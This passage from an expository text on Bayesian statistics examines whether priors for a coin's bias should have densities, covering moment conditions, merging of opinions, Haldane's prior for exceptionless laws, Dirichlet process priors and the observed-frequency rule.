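A prior can have a density and still exclude a large range of values. The uniform prior from 0 to 1/2 has density 2 up to 1/2 and 0 above it. It satisfies all three conditions, but its forecasts failed to approach 0.7 in the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time.

A prior with a density gives probability zero to every set of length zero, but it may also give probability zero to some sets of positive length. If the density f is positive everywhere, except perhaps on a set of length zero, then the prior and length have the same null sets, and length has density 1/f relative to the prior. Two forecasters whose priors have positive densities therefore satisfy the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, and each is certain that their opinions will merge.

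Forecasts will follow the observed frequency if every interval between 0 and 1 has positive probability. A prior with a density can meet this weaker condition even if its density is not positive everywhere. We can build an example by listing the rational numbers between 0 and 1, putting an interval of length 1/4 around the first, 1/8 around the second, 1/16 around the third and so on, and spreading the prior evenly over the part of the union of these intervals that lies between 0 and 1. Every interval between 0 and 1 contains a rational number and so has positive probability. But the union has length at most 1/2, so the prior gives probability zero to a set of length at least 1/2.

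### A test using the number of heads

For densities with an upper bound, a classical result in the theory of moments translates the condition on sets of values of θ into one on the probabilities of something a forecaster can observe, the number of heads. Andrei Markov asked which sequences of numbers are the moments of a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density never exceeds a given c, and Felix Hausdorff found the answer. Diaconis and Freedman (2004), in *The Markov moment problem and de Finetti's theorem. I*, connected this result with exchangeable sequences.

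Lasserre (2013), in *Borel measures with a density on a compact semi-algebraic set*, states Hausdorff's condition in terms of repeated differences of the moments. For a coin, these differences are the probabilities of mixed strings, such as p₂ − p₃ for heads, heads, tails. In these terms, the mixing measure μ has a density bounded by c exactly when

P(k heads in n tosses) ≤ c/(n + 1) for all n and k.

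One direction is easy to prove. The uniform prior gives each possible number of heads in n tosses probability 1/(n + 1), so a prior with a density of at most c gives each number a probability of at most c/(n + 1).

For the other direction, we assume the bound holds and consider an interval of length ℓ. At most nℓ + 1 of the possible numbers of heads give a proportion in the interval, so the proportion falls there with probability at most c(nℓ + 1)/(n + 1), which tends to cℓ. The forecaster's distribution for the proportion of heads converges to μ, so μ assigns the interval probability at most cℓ. By covering other sets with intervals, we get μ(A) ≤ cλ(A) for every set A. This is the small-set condition with δ = ε/c, so μ has a density, which is at most c except on a set of length zero.

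The uniform prior meets the bound exactly, with c = 1. It is the only prior that does, since n + 1 probabilities that sum to 1 can all be at most 1/(n + 1) only if they are equal. The uniform prior from 0 to 1/2 needs c = 2. For someone certain that the coin is fair, the most probable result of ten tosses is five heads, with probability 0.246, so c must be at least 11 × 0.246, or about 2.7. With 100 tosses c must be at least 8.0, and with 1,000 at least 25.3. No c is large enough for every n. For the half-adherent prior, the required c grows faster with n, because that prior gives more than half its probability to no heads, however many tosses there are.

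*On Hausdorff's moment problem in higher dimensions* (Knill, 2000) proves that, for any reference measure, a prior has a density of at most C with respect to that measure exactly when the forecaster gives each string at most C times its probability under the measure. For example, if the reference measure is half uniform and half a point mass at θ = 1/2, a forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair meets this condition with C = 2.

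Some densities have no upper limit, and for them the bound fails. Under the density 1/(2√θ), the probability of no heads in 100 tosses is about 0.088, so c must be at least 8.9, which is slightly worse than for the point mass at 1/2. The most probable count therefore cannot separate a prior that has a density from one that does not. What separates them is whether a small share of the counts can hold most of the probability. The mixing measure has a density, bounded or not, exactly when

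for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every n, any selection of fewer than δ(n + 1) of the possible counts has total probability below ε.

This is the small-set condition with counts in place of values of θ, and nearly the same arguments prove it. Someone certain that the coin is fair assigns more than 95 percent probability to getting between 4,900 and 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses, a range that contains about 2 percent of the possible counts. For a million tosses, a range with about the same probability contains only 0.2 percent of the possible counts. Under the density 1/(2√θ), by contrast, the lowest 2 percent of the counts have only about 14 percent of the probability, however long the sequence.

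These tests require forecasts for every n. As Lasserre points out, failure for one c may only mean that c was too small. For forecasts of up to n tosses, c = n + 1 always satisfies the bound, because no probability exceeds 1. A prior spread evenly between 0.4999 and 0.5001 has density 5,000, and the forecasts of someone certain that the coin is fair also satisfy the bound for c = 5,000 up to about 39 million tosses.

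The tests also apply only to the countably additive counterpart. The rational prior passes with c = 1 because it gives every count of heads the same probability as the uniform prior does, although it satisfies none of the three conditions. The shrinking-interval prior gives probability 0 to every set of length zero but fails as badly as possible, since it gives probability 1 to no heads in n tosses. So a forecaster who accepts only finite additivity can meet the observable version of the requirement with a prior that has no density and is not countably additive.

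### Densities for the data

"Density" can also refer to the distribution of the observations given the parameter, called the *sampling distribution*. For a coin, this distribution consists of two probabilities, θ and 1 − θ, and Bayes's formula doesn't require the prior to have a density.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, consider two engineers at a nuclear plant with four safety components. One is certain that the failure rate is 0.1, and the other gives probability 1/2 each to 0.01 and 0.19. Neither prior has a density. Both engineers give any given component a 0.1 probability of failing, but the second gives more than six times as much probability to all four failing at once. If one component fails, the second engineer's probability for the higher rate rises to 0.19/(0.01 + 0.19), or 95 percent, and the probability that the next component fails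 rises to 0.181.

When the observations are real numbers, an exact value usually has probability zero, and dividing probabilities gives 0/0. Bayes's formula then uses sampling densities. If f(x | θ) is the density of an observation x given θ, the posterior probability of a set A after observations x₁, …, xₙ is

∫ f(x₁ | θ)…f(xₙ | θ) dν(θ) over A, divided by the same integral over all θ.

The sampling densities must all be relative to one reference measure on the space of observations, but the prior ν needs no density. Suppose a measurement has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around an unknown mean, which is 0 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. At a reading of 1.5, the sampling densities for means 0 and 2 are in the ratio 1 to e, so the posterior probability that the mean is 2 is e/(1 + e), or about 73 percent.

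Bayes' formula needs sampling densities as well as a prior density. Suppose θ is uniform and an instrument reports it without error. Given θ, the reading has all its probability at one point. No σ-finite measure can give positive mass to uncountably many points, so the sampling distributions have no densities with respect to a common reference measure. If we instead use the probability of the reading given θ as the likelihood, it is 1 at a single value of θ and 0 elsewhere, so its average under the uniform prior is 0. The formula then gives 0/0 for every posterior probability, even though the reading determines θ.

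Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2013), in *Exchangeable sequences driven by an absolutely continuous random measure*, ask when an exchangeable forecaster is certain that the sampling distribution has a density. Statisticians often assume this by placing the prior on a set of densities. Berti and colleagues want to derive it from the joint distributions of finitely many observations, since they agree with de Finetti that only assumptions about observable facts make sense. A necessary condition is that, for every n, the first n observations have a joint density.

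They show that this is not sufficient. In their example, an infinite list of sizes is drawn once and used for every observation. The first size is between 1/2 and 1, the second between 1/9 and 1/4, the third between 1/64 and 1/27, and so on. For each observation, a fair coin is flipped for every size, and the observation is the sum of the sizes whose flips land heads.

Given the sizes, the possible sums form tiny clusters. The first five sizes leave 32 clusters with a total length below 0.001, and this length shrinks to zero as more sizes are included, so the sampling distribution has no density. But a forecaster who does not know the sizes has a joint density for any number n of observations. The list almost surely contains n consecutive sizes that the coin tosses assign so that the first enters only the first observation, the second only the second, and so on. Each observation then contains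 a size of its own, drawn from a continuous range, which smooths their joint distribution.

The forecaster can still predict. Her density for the next observation is the joint density of n + 1 observations divided by that of the n she has seen, which requires neither a prior density nor sampling densities. But her predictions do not converge in the strongest sense. The averages of continuous functions under her predictions approach their averages under the sampling distribution, but that distribution puts all its probability on a set of length zero, to which her predictive density always gives probability zero. Berti and colleagues had conjectured for some time that this could not happen when the joint densities exist. They prove that the sampling distribution has a density exactly when the joint densities exist and the predictive densities do not concentrate on ever smaller sets as the data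 accumulate.

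## Reasons for requiring a density, and what it costs

A forecaster who requires a prior density must give probability zero to every exact value of θ, including 1/2 and 1. Textbooks rarely argue for requiring a density. The four possible justifications concern whether Bayes's formula always gives an answer, whether people who watch the same tosses come to agree, how fast the posterior concentrates around the observed frequency, and how easy the calculations are.

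### Predictions that always exist

Bayes's formula divides by the probability of the data, so it fails when that probability is zero. If the prior has a density, every finite string of coin tosses has positive probability. The likelihood θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is positive for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, and a density gives the end points probability zero. The probability of the string is the average of this likelihood under the prior, so we only need to show that a positive function has a positive average.

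Under a countably additive prior, any function g that is positive for every θ has a positive average. Let Gₘ be the set of values of θ for which g exceeds 1/m. Every θ belongs to Gₘ once m is large enough, so by countable additivity the probabilities of G₁, G₂, G₃, … tend to 1. Some Gₘ therefore has positive probability, and the average of g is at least that probability divided by m. *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications* (2023) uses the same fact for infinite-dimensional parameters.

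A merely finitely additive prior can break the rule. Suppose the whole prior adheres to 0 along the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and let g(θ) = θ. Each Gₘ contains only finitely many of the fractions, so it has probability zero, although every fraction belongs to some Gₘ. The average of θ is 0, so heads has probability zero on the first toss, even though every possible value of θ gives it a positive chance. If a head comes up, Bayes's formula gives 0/0. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) proves that a coherent set of conditional expectations exists even in such cases, but the formula does not give them.

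This argument counts against the wholly adherent prior, but it does not justify requiring a density. By the same reasoning, any countably additive prior that puts some weight on chances strictly between 0 and 1 gives every string positive probability, even if it puts all its weight on the coin being fair. More generally, the version of Bayes's theorem in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (2019) gives a unique posterior under any countably additive prior, provided that the likelihood is strictly positive and has a finite average.

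For a coin, the formula does not require even countable additivity. It needs only a prior that gives positive probability to some interval bounded away from 0 and 1, such as 0.01 to 0.99. The likelihood has a positive minimum on that interval, so finite additivity is enough to make its average positive. The half-adherent and rational priors both meet this condition. The owner of Savage's trick penny has a countably additive prior that does not meet it, so she gives heads-then-tails probability zero.

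### Agreement about what is impossible

Two forecasters whose prior densities are positive everywhere give probability zero to the same sets of θ, so they meet the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem. Forecasters whose priors have no density can meet it too. Suppose one forecaster gives θ = 1/2 probability 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and both spread the rest uniformly. They give probability zero to the same sets, so each is certain that their opinions will merge.

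A density that is zero over some range, like the uniform prior from 0 to 1/2, doesn't guarantee agreement, so this argument requires a positive density. That requirement produces agreement partly by excluding anyone who thinks the coin might be exactly fair.

Under weaker conditions, forecasts can still merge in a weaker sense, which for coins means that two forecasters' probabilities for any given string of future tosses approach each other. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, call a prior consistent if, for every θ, the posterior almost surely concentrates around θ when the tosses come from a coin with that θ. For a coin, a prior is consistent exactly when it gives every interval positive probability. They prove that a prior is consistent if and only if every other Bayesian is certain that her forecasts and those based on that prior will merge in this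 weaker sense.

A forecaster can be certain that another's forecasts will converge to hers even if their priors have different null sets. If she holds the Cantor prior and he holds the uniform prior, she is certain that θ is in a set of length zero, to which he gives probability zero. She is still certain that his forecasts will converge to hers, because his prior gives positive probability to every interval.

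He cannot be sure that her forecasts will approach his, because he gives probability 1/3 to θ being between 1/3 and 2/3, where her prior has no weight. Suppose the coin is fair. Whenever heads are ahead of tails by d, her odds on θ being at least 2/3, against its being at most 1/3, are at least 2ᵈ to 1. A lead of ten heads makes these odds at least 1,024 to 1, and a lead of ten tails makes them at most 1 to 1,024. With a fair coin both leads occur again and again, so her forecasts keep swinging between values near 1/3 and values near 2/3 for ever, while his settle at 1/2.

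### A guaranteed speed

A forecaster may want to know how many tosses she needs before the data outweigh her prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, answered this with bounds that hold for every possible record, without even a set of exceptions of probability zero. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, state their condition as a lower bound on the weight of small neighbourhoods. For a coin, there must be a function φ, positive for every ε > 0, such that

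ν(θ is within ε of p) ≥ φ(ε) for every p from 0 to 1.

The posterior odds that θ is within ε of the observed proportion of heads then grow at least exponentially with the number of tosses, at a rate that depends only on φ and ε.

The coin case is short enough to work out. After n tosses with a proportion f of heads, the likelihood of θ is e⁻ⁿᴰ times its largest value, where

D = f ln(f/θ) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − θ)).

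This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how badly θ fits the observed proportion. Two bounds on it are enough:

- If θ differs from f by more than ε, then D is at least 2ε². This is Pinsker's inequality.
- Take the interval of length ε²/4 that starts at f and runs upwards if f is at most 1/2, and downwards otherwise. Every θ in it has D at most ε².

Let w be the prior probability of the short interval. The posterior odds that θ is within ε of f are then at least w exp(−nε²)/exp(−2nε²) = w exp(nε²).

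If the density is at least c everywhere, then w is at least cε²/4. The uniform prior has c = 1, so with ε = 0.1 and 2,000 tosses, the odds are at least 0.0025 × e²⁰, or about 1.2 million to 1, however the tosses came out.

The derivation does not use a density. If a forecaster puts half of her prior on θ = 1/2 and spreads the rest uniformly, w is at least half as large as before, and the guaranteed odds are still about 600,000 to 1. The rational prior gives every interval the same probability as the uniform prior, so it has the same guarantee. Every prior that gives weight to all intervals satisfies the condition for some φ, because finitely many short intervals cover the range from 0 to 1. A density only helps to show how large φ is.

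A forecaster whose density is positive for every θ between 0 and 1 can still learn very slowly near the ends. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2016) uses the density proportional to e^(−1/θ), which is nearly zero when θ is near 0. After n tails and no heads, the posterior density is roughly proportional to e^(−1/θ − nθ), with its peak near θ = 1/√n. After 10,000 tails in a row, a forecaster with this density still gives heads a probability of about 1 percent, while Laplace's rule gives 1 in 10,002. She needs about a million tails to get down to 1 in 1,000.

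In the paper's example, a physician compares two treatments by their rates of a rare, life-threatening complication. An error of one percentage point matters a great deal there, though it rarely would for a coin. The paper proves that, for densities that behave like a power of θ near 0 and a power of 1 − θ near 1, the relative error is probably small once the expected number of complications in the data passes a fixed threshold, however rare the complications are. With the uniform prior, 2/ε³ expected complications are enough for the relative error to be below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 expected complications.

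Here too the physician could add a point mass at θ = 0. The first complication would rule out that value, and her estimates would then be those of the uniform prior. With 2,000 complications expected, the chance of seeing none is negligible.

### Calculation, and a definite answer

Densities are convenient. With a Beta density, a forecaster updates by adding the numbers of heads and tails to the two exponents. Point masses add little difficulty, since she can update each part of the prior separately and then reweight the parts by the probability each gave the data. Whatever the prior is, the posterior has a density relative to it, equal to the likelihood divided by its average under the prior. *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications* accordingly treats the measure as primary and its density as secondary.

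Statisticians also hope that densities will settle which conditional distribution to use when the data have probability zero, but a density for the prior isn't enough. For the instrument that reports a uniformly distributed θ without error, the sensible posterior after a reading of x puts all its probability on θ = x. Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 paper gives an alternative that differs only after a reading of 0, when it puts all its probability on θ = 1/2. Since that reading has probability zero, the alternative satisfies the formal definition equally well. Diaconis and Freedman call it "stupid", but the prior's density doesn't exclude it. A density for the reading given θ would help. *A Remark on the Assumptions of Bayes' Theorem* (2011) states the conditions for Bayes's formula in terms of that density, with an arbitrary prior.

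Even when every quantity has a density, a prediction can depend on how the forecaster conditions on an event of probability zero. Suppose two coins have unknown biases θ₁ and θ₂, with a uniform density over the square of possible pairs, and the forecaster learns that the biases are equal. If she treats this as the limit of "the difference θ₁ − θ₂ is close to 0", the remaining pairs form a strip of constant width along the diagonal. The common bias is then uniform, and heads has probability 1/2. If she treats it as the limit of "the ratio θ₁/θ₂ is close to 1", the strip widens in proportion to the bias. The common bias then has density 2θ, and heads has probability 2/3. As with the meridians on the globe, a density settles the answer only after someone has chosen the coordinates.

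### Laws without exceptions

The best-known drawback of requiring a density is that "every toss lands heads" has probability zero, no matter how many heads have been observed. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* reports that many scholars, including Laplace, saw early on that Laplace's rule does not suit cases where background knowledge suggests that a law might hold. In 1847, Augustus De Morgan calculated that if 100 cases have all conformed to a law and 1,000 remain, the rule puts the odds at 1,000 to 101 against all the rest conforming. He found this "at variance with all our notions" and attributed the difference to what people already know about the regularity of nature.

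In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, following C. D. Broad, proposed to give the law a positive prior probability of its own. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a specific version in 1932. Put half of the prior on θ = 1 and spread the other half uniformly. Ten heads in a row have probability 1 under the first half and 1/11 under the second, so

P(θ = 1 | 10 heads) = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/22) = 11/12.

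After n heads, the probability that all later tosses are heads is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the value Laplace gave for the next toss alone. With heads and tails exchanged, Haldane's prior is the countably additive counterpart of the half-adherent prior.

The table compares it with some alternatives after ten heads and no tails.

| Prior | Next toss is heads | Next 10,000 are all heads | Every later toss is heads |
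|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.917 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Half uniform, half spread evenly from 0.999 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.092 | 0 |
| Half uniform, half on θ = 1 | 0.993 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Half uniform, a quarter each on θ = 0 and θ = 1 | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

Someone who wants to keep densities would naturally replace the point mass with a narrow hump near 1, as in the second row. The hump approximates the point mass very well for the next toss but quite badly for the next 10,000. A narrower hump would do better at 10,000 but fail for longer runs. For any horizon fixed in advance, some density is good enough, so requiring a density is a loss only for someone who wants to express confidence in the law itself, or in runs whose length she can't bound beforehand.

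Whether she should give an exact value positive probability depends on the subject. Few people believe that a physical coin has a bias of exactly 1/2. Exact laws are much more natural in mathematics, and the Haldane paper uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014 computers had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Under a prior with a density, these confirmations are no evidence for the conjecture as a whole. However, the cases come in a definite order and may not be exchangeable.

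The paper also discusses what a point mass on θ = 1 means. A sequence of tosses can have a limiting frequency of heads equal to 1 and still contain infinitely many tails, for example on every prime-numbered toss. But if the forecaster treats the tosses as a mixture of ordinary coins, she must also hold that a coin with θ = 1 lands heads on every toss with probability 1.

An assumption that seems harmless and doesn't mention densities can still imply that the prior has one. In the 1920s the philosopher W. E. Johnson considered exchangeable observations of three or more kinds, where every finite string has positive probability. He assumed that the probability of seeing a given kind next depends only on how many observations there have been and how many were of that kind. He proved that, unless the observations are independent, the prior belongs to the *Dirichlet* family, which extends the Beta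 densities to several categories. These Dirichlet priors give probability zero to every law of the form "all observations are of this kind".

Rudolf Carnap later built his inductive logic on the same assumption, and critics objected to this consequence. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka, Ilkka Niiniluoto and others let predictions depend also on how many kinds have appeared so far. The resulting priors can include point masses for the laws. For example, if balls can be any of three colours, someone who has seen only white and black ones can give positive probability to the third colour never appearing.

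### What the requirement keeps out and lets in

A prior with a density gives probability zero to every single value of the proportion, not just to universal laws. Suppose a forecaster draws with replacement from an urn that she knows contains ten balls. The proportion of white balls must be one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the natural prior spreads its probability over them. If she used a density instead, she would give probability zero to the true proportion, whatever it was.

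She learns well with her discrete prior too. The 2023 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues extends the 1990 theorem to priors like hers, whose *support* (the smallest closed set with prior probability 1) has gaps. The extended theorem requires a lower bound only on the prior weight of neighbourhoods around values in the support. For every record to which Bayes's formula applies, the posterior then concentrates exponentially fast on the values in the support whose divergence from the observed proportion is close to the minimum.

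The same theorem applies to a bad prior that has a density. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 1/2 and 90 percent of the tosses are heads, the best fit in the support is 1/2, so the posterior concentrates just below it. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.494, and with more tosses in the same proportion it approaches 1/2 but never exceeds it. Requiring a density admits this prior and rejects the urn prior, so it is a poor test of whether someone can learn.

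### Infinitely many categories

For a coin, length is a natural reference measure. If the observations can fall into infinitely many categories, θ becomes an infinite list of probabilities, and there is nothing comparable to length. *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications* cites the theorem that Lebesgue measure, the extension of length, area and volume, does not exist in infinitely many dimensions. A ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one centred half a unit out along each axis. If moving a ball does not change its size, all these small balls have the same size, so either that size is zero or the large ball has infinite size.

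Approximating infinitely many categories with larger and larger finite numbers of them does not solve the problem. Under a uniform density over the possible probabilities of K categories, the probability that the next observation falls in a category seen k times in n observations is (k + 1)/(n + K). With a million categories, a forecaster who has seen category 7 ten times out of ten gives it a probability of about 1 in 91,000 on the next observation. As K grows, this probability tends to zero for every category, as in the infinite lottery.

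Statisticians often use a *Dirichlet process* prior instead, for which the forecaster has to choose a positive number M. In one version, the first observation is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. After n observations, the next is a new uniform random number with probability M/(M + n), and otherwise repeats one of the earlier observations, chosen at random. This works like a Pólya urn with unlimited colours.

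Suppose one forecaster chooses M = 1 and another M = 2. In a million observations the first expects about 14 different values and the second about 27. Each gives probability 1 to the event that the number of different values in n observations, divided by ln n, tends to their own M as n grows, and the other gives that event probability zero. Their priors are therefore *mutually singular*, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. Diaconis and Freedman describe mutual singularity as the usual situation for Dirichlet priors. Yet, as with the coin, forecasters who disagree completely about infinitary events can nearly agree about the next observation. After n observations, these two forecasters' probabilities for the next one never differ by more than 1/n.

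The weaker condition that works well for coins fails in this setting. Freedman constructed a prior over distributions on the positive integers that gives weight to every neighbourhood of a certain geometric distribution. When the data come from that distribution, the posterior almost surely concentrates on a different one. Giving the quantity of interest a density does not rule out such failures. In another example, from Diaconis and Freedman, a statistician measures an unknown centre with symmetric errors. She gives the centre a normal density and uses a symmetrised Dirichlet prior for the distribution of the errors. For some smooth error distributions, her estimate oscillates for ever between two wrong values, although the average of the measurements would converge to the centre.

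### Substitutes for a density

Someone who wants the benefits of a density for coin tosses without the drawbacks has two main options. One is to require countable additivity and some weight on every interval. The other is to keep densities but change the reference measure to length plus point masses at agreed values, such as 0, 1/2 and 1, and require the density to be positive everywhere, including at those points.

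| Requirement on the prior | Forecasts follow the observed frequency | Any two people who meet it rule out the same sets of θ | "Every toss lands heads" can have positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A density relative to length | not always | not always | no |
| A positive density relative to length | yes | yes | no |
| Countable additivity and weight on every interval | yes | not always | yes |
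| A positive density relative to length plus agreed point masses | yes | yes | yes, if θ = 1 is one of them |

All four give every finite string positive probability. The third requirement is the better choice for forecasting because it includes only conditions that affect learning. Its countable additivity matters only for infinitary events.

The fourth is useful when people want to be certain of full merging, but they must first agree on the list of special values. The list could include every rational number, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everyone would then have to give each rational value a positive probability, and the list would still exclude anyone who suspected that θ was exactly 1/√2. For any countable group of countably additive forecasters, a weighted average of their priors is a reference measure relative to which each prior has a density. Using it makes their calculations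 uniform but doesn't resolve their disagreement about which sets have probability zero.

The fourth requirement also extends poorly to infinitely many categories. Diaconis and Freedman found that, in this setting, mixing a Dirichlet prior with a point mass on a single long-tailed distribution can make the posterior converge to the wrong answer, although it would have converged to the right one under the Dirichlet prior alone. Jeffreys had recommended similar priors for testing hypotheses.

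They advise testing a prior on invented data before using it, a method they credit to I. J. Good. The forecaster imagines a record, computes the posterior, and asks whether she would accept it. For example, if her prior is uniform from 0 to 1/2 and she imagines 90 heads in 100 tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is 0.494. If she would not accept that forecast, she has reason to change her prior before the first toss.

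## Predictions after data of probability zero, and the observed-frequency rule

The simplest way to predict a coin, and one that seems to need no prior, is to take the proportion of heads so far as the probability of heads on the next toss. After seven heads in ten tosses, this *observed-frequency rule* gives 7/10, while Laplace's rule gives 8/12. But an exchangeable forecaster who follows the observed-frequency rule from the first toss on gives probability zero to nearly every record she could see, including any with seven heads in ten tosses.

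### Why mixed records get probability zero

After a single head, the proportion of heads is 1, so the rule gives a second head probability 1. Heads-then-tails therefore has probability zero, and by exchangeability so does tails-then-heads. Any longer string that contains both results is a rearrangement of one that begins with heads, tails, so it has probability zero too. Only the all-heads and all-tails strings can have positive probability. The rule is undefined on the first toss, where it gives 0/0. If the forecaster gives heads probability 1/2 on that toss, she must give probability 1/2 to all heads and 1/2 to all tails, as the owner of Savage's trick penny does.

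She might try to avoid this by applying the rule only to records that contain both results, and predicting as she likes after an unbroken run. That works if the number of tosses is limited. Suppose there are N + 1 tosses in all, and she follows the rule after every mixed record of N tosses. Lad and Sanfilippo show that, for j from 1 to N, her probability of exactly j heads must then be c/(j(N + 1 − j)) for some constant c. These probabilities sum to 2cH/(N + 1), where

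H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

and the sum cannot exceed 1. Given j heads in N + 1 tosses, the first two tosses differ with probability 2j(N + 1 − j)/(N(N + 1)). When we average this over j, the factors involving j cancel, and the result is 2c/(N + 1), which is at most 1/H. The bound is 0.19 for 101 tosses and 0.07 for a million and one. Since H grows without limit, an infinite exchangeable sequence again gives mixed records probability zero.

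Nor can she wait until she has plenty of data before adopting the rule. Writing p(n, k) for the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses, the earlier condition for exchangeability can be rearranged as

p(n, k) = p(n + 1, k) / [1 − p(n + 1, k + 1) + p(n + 1, k)].

If the forecasts after n + 1 tosses are k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1), then p(n, k) = k/n. So anyone who uses the observed-frequency rule for all mixed records of 100 tosses must also use it for mixed records of 99 tosses, 98 tosses and so on down to two. Lad and Sanfilippo point out that this is awkward for people who trust an observed frequency only in large samples.

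### Haldane's improper prior

The rule is also a limit of ordinary Bayesian forecasts. With a prior density proportional to θ^(ε−1)(1 − θ)^(ε−1), the Beta(ε, ε) prior, the forecast after k heads in n tosses is

(k + ε)/(n + 2ε).

The forecaster in effect adds ε imaginary heads and ε imaginary tails to the record, whereas Laplace adds one of each. As ε shrinks to 0, the forecast tends to k/n.

Setting ε = 0 gives the curve 1/(θ(1 − θ)), known as *Haldane's improper prior*. It is not the prior from the previous section that has a point mass at θ = 1. The area under this curve is infinite because it rises too steeply at both ends. But multiplying it by the likelihood of a mixed record gives θᵏ⁻¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which has a finite area and an average of exactly k/n. After one head and one tail, the product is flat, so from then on the forecaster follows Laplace's rule, with the observed head and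 tail replacing the two imaginary tosses.

When ε is small, the Beta(ε, ε) prior puts most of its probability close to 0 and 1. The probability that θ is between 0.01 and 0.99 is about 4.5 percent for ε = 0.01 and under half a percent for ε = 0.001. The generalised limit gives probability 0 to every single value and to every interval bounded away from 0 and 1, so half of the probability adheres to 0 and half to 1. The countably additive counterpart puts probability 1/2 on each end point, as in the trick penny example.

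### A second limit with different forecasts

Now suppose that θ is either δ or 1 − δ, with probability 1/2 each, and let δ shrink to 0. This could describe someone who watches a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed and misreads each toss with probability δ. In the limit, half of the probability again adheres to 0 and half to 1, and every string has the same probability as before.

After heads, heads, tails, the likelihood is (1 − δ)²δ if θ is 1 − δ and δ²(1 − δ) if θ is δ. These are in the ratio 1 − δ to δ, so θ = 1 − δ has posterior probability 1 − δ. The probability of heads next is

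(1 − δ)² + δ²,

which tends to 1. The Beta priors give (2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε), which tends to 2/3.

| Record | Probability of heads next, Beta limit | Probability of heads next, misreading limit |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 1 | 1 |
| One head, one tail | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two heads, one tail | 2/3 | 1 |
| Seven heads, three tails | 7/10 | 1 |
| 501 heads, 499 tails | 0.501 | 1 |

Many other answers are possible. Suppose the trick penny has weight 1 − η and some other prior has weight η. A mixed record rules out the penny, so the forecast is that of the other prior, however small η is. After heads, heads, tails, the forecast is 3/5 if the other prior is uniform and 0.1 if it puts all its weight on θ = 0.1. As η shrinks to 0, the string probabilities tend to those of the penny alone.

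A complete finitely additive prior, which gives a probability to every set of values of θ, can leave the forecast after data of probability zero undetermined. Suppose we mix a uniform prior with weight √ε into the Beta(ε, ε) prior and let ε tend to 0. The weight of the uniform part shrinks to 0, so every set of values has the same limiting probability as it would without that part. But heads, heads, tails has probability about ε/4 under the Beta part, and the uniform part contributes √ε/12, which is much larger when ε is small. After this sequence, the forecast probability of heads therefore tends to 3/5, instead of the 2/3 it would tend to without the uniform part.

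### Conditional probabilities as a starting point

The posterior predictive distribution after data of probability zero is a separate judgement. De Finetti and Dubins allow for this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. For de Finetti, P(A | B) is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if A and B both happen and is refunded if B does not. A forecaster can name such a price for "heads next, given heads, heads, tails" even if she gives that condition probability zero.

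The usual test of coherence is too weak to constrain these prices. Suppose that, conditional on heads, heads, tails, she pays 2/3 for a ticket on heads and 2/3 for a ticket on tails. She loses 1/3 if that record occurs but gets her money back otherwise, so the loss is not guaranteed. A theorem in Lane and Sudderth (1983), *Coherent and Continuous Inference*, is too weak for the same reason. Under the theorem, in settings that include coin tossing, coherent inferences must be the posteriors of some proper, countably additive prior. The observed-frequency rule meets this requirement with the trick-penny prior, because records of probability zero don't affect the averages involved.

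Armstrong and Sudderth (1985), in *Locally Coherent Rates of Exchange*, propose a stricter test. Prices are *locally coherent* if no finite collection of trades loses money in every case where one of the events being traded occurs. The two tickets above fail, since she loses whenever the bets are on. Locally coherent prices correspond exactly to conditional probabilities with these properties:

- For every event B that is logically possible, P(· | B) is a finitely additive probability that gives B itself probability 1.
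- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | A and C), provided that A and C can happen together.

When P(A | C) is positive, the second property is the usual ratio formula. When P(A | C) is zero, it becomes 0 = 0 and does not determine P(B | A and C). The property still requires forecasts after different mixed records to be consistent with each other. For example, after heads, heads, tails, the probability of two more heads must equal the probability of heads on the fourth toss times the probability of heads on the fifth given that the fourth was heads. Armstrong and Sudderth also prove that any locally coherent set of prices can be extended to all pairs of events, so a forecaster who has stated only a few conditional probabilities can always supply the rest.

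They describe the structure of the result with a theorem of Alfréd Rényi and Peter Krauss, which sorts events into ranks. Event A has a lower rank than event B if P(A | A or B) = 0. Each rank has its own measure, which is positive and finite for events of that rank, zero for events of lower rank and infinite for events of higher rank. P(A | B) is the measure of "A and B" divided by the measure of B, using the measure for B's rank.

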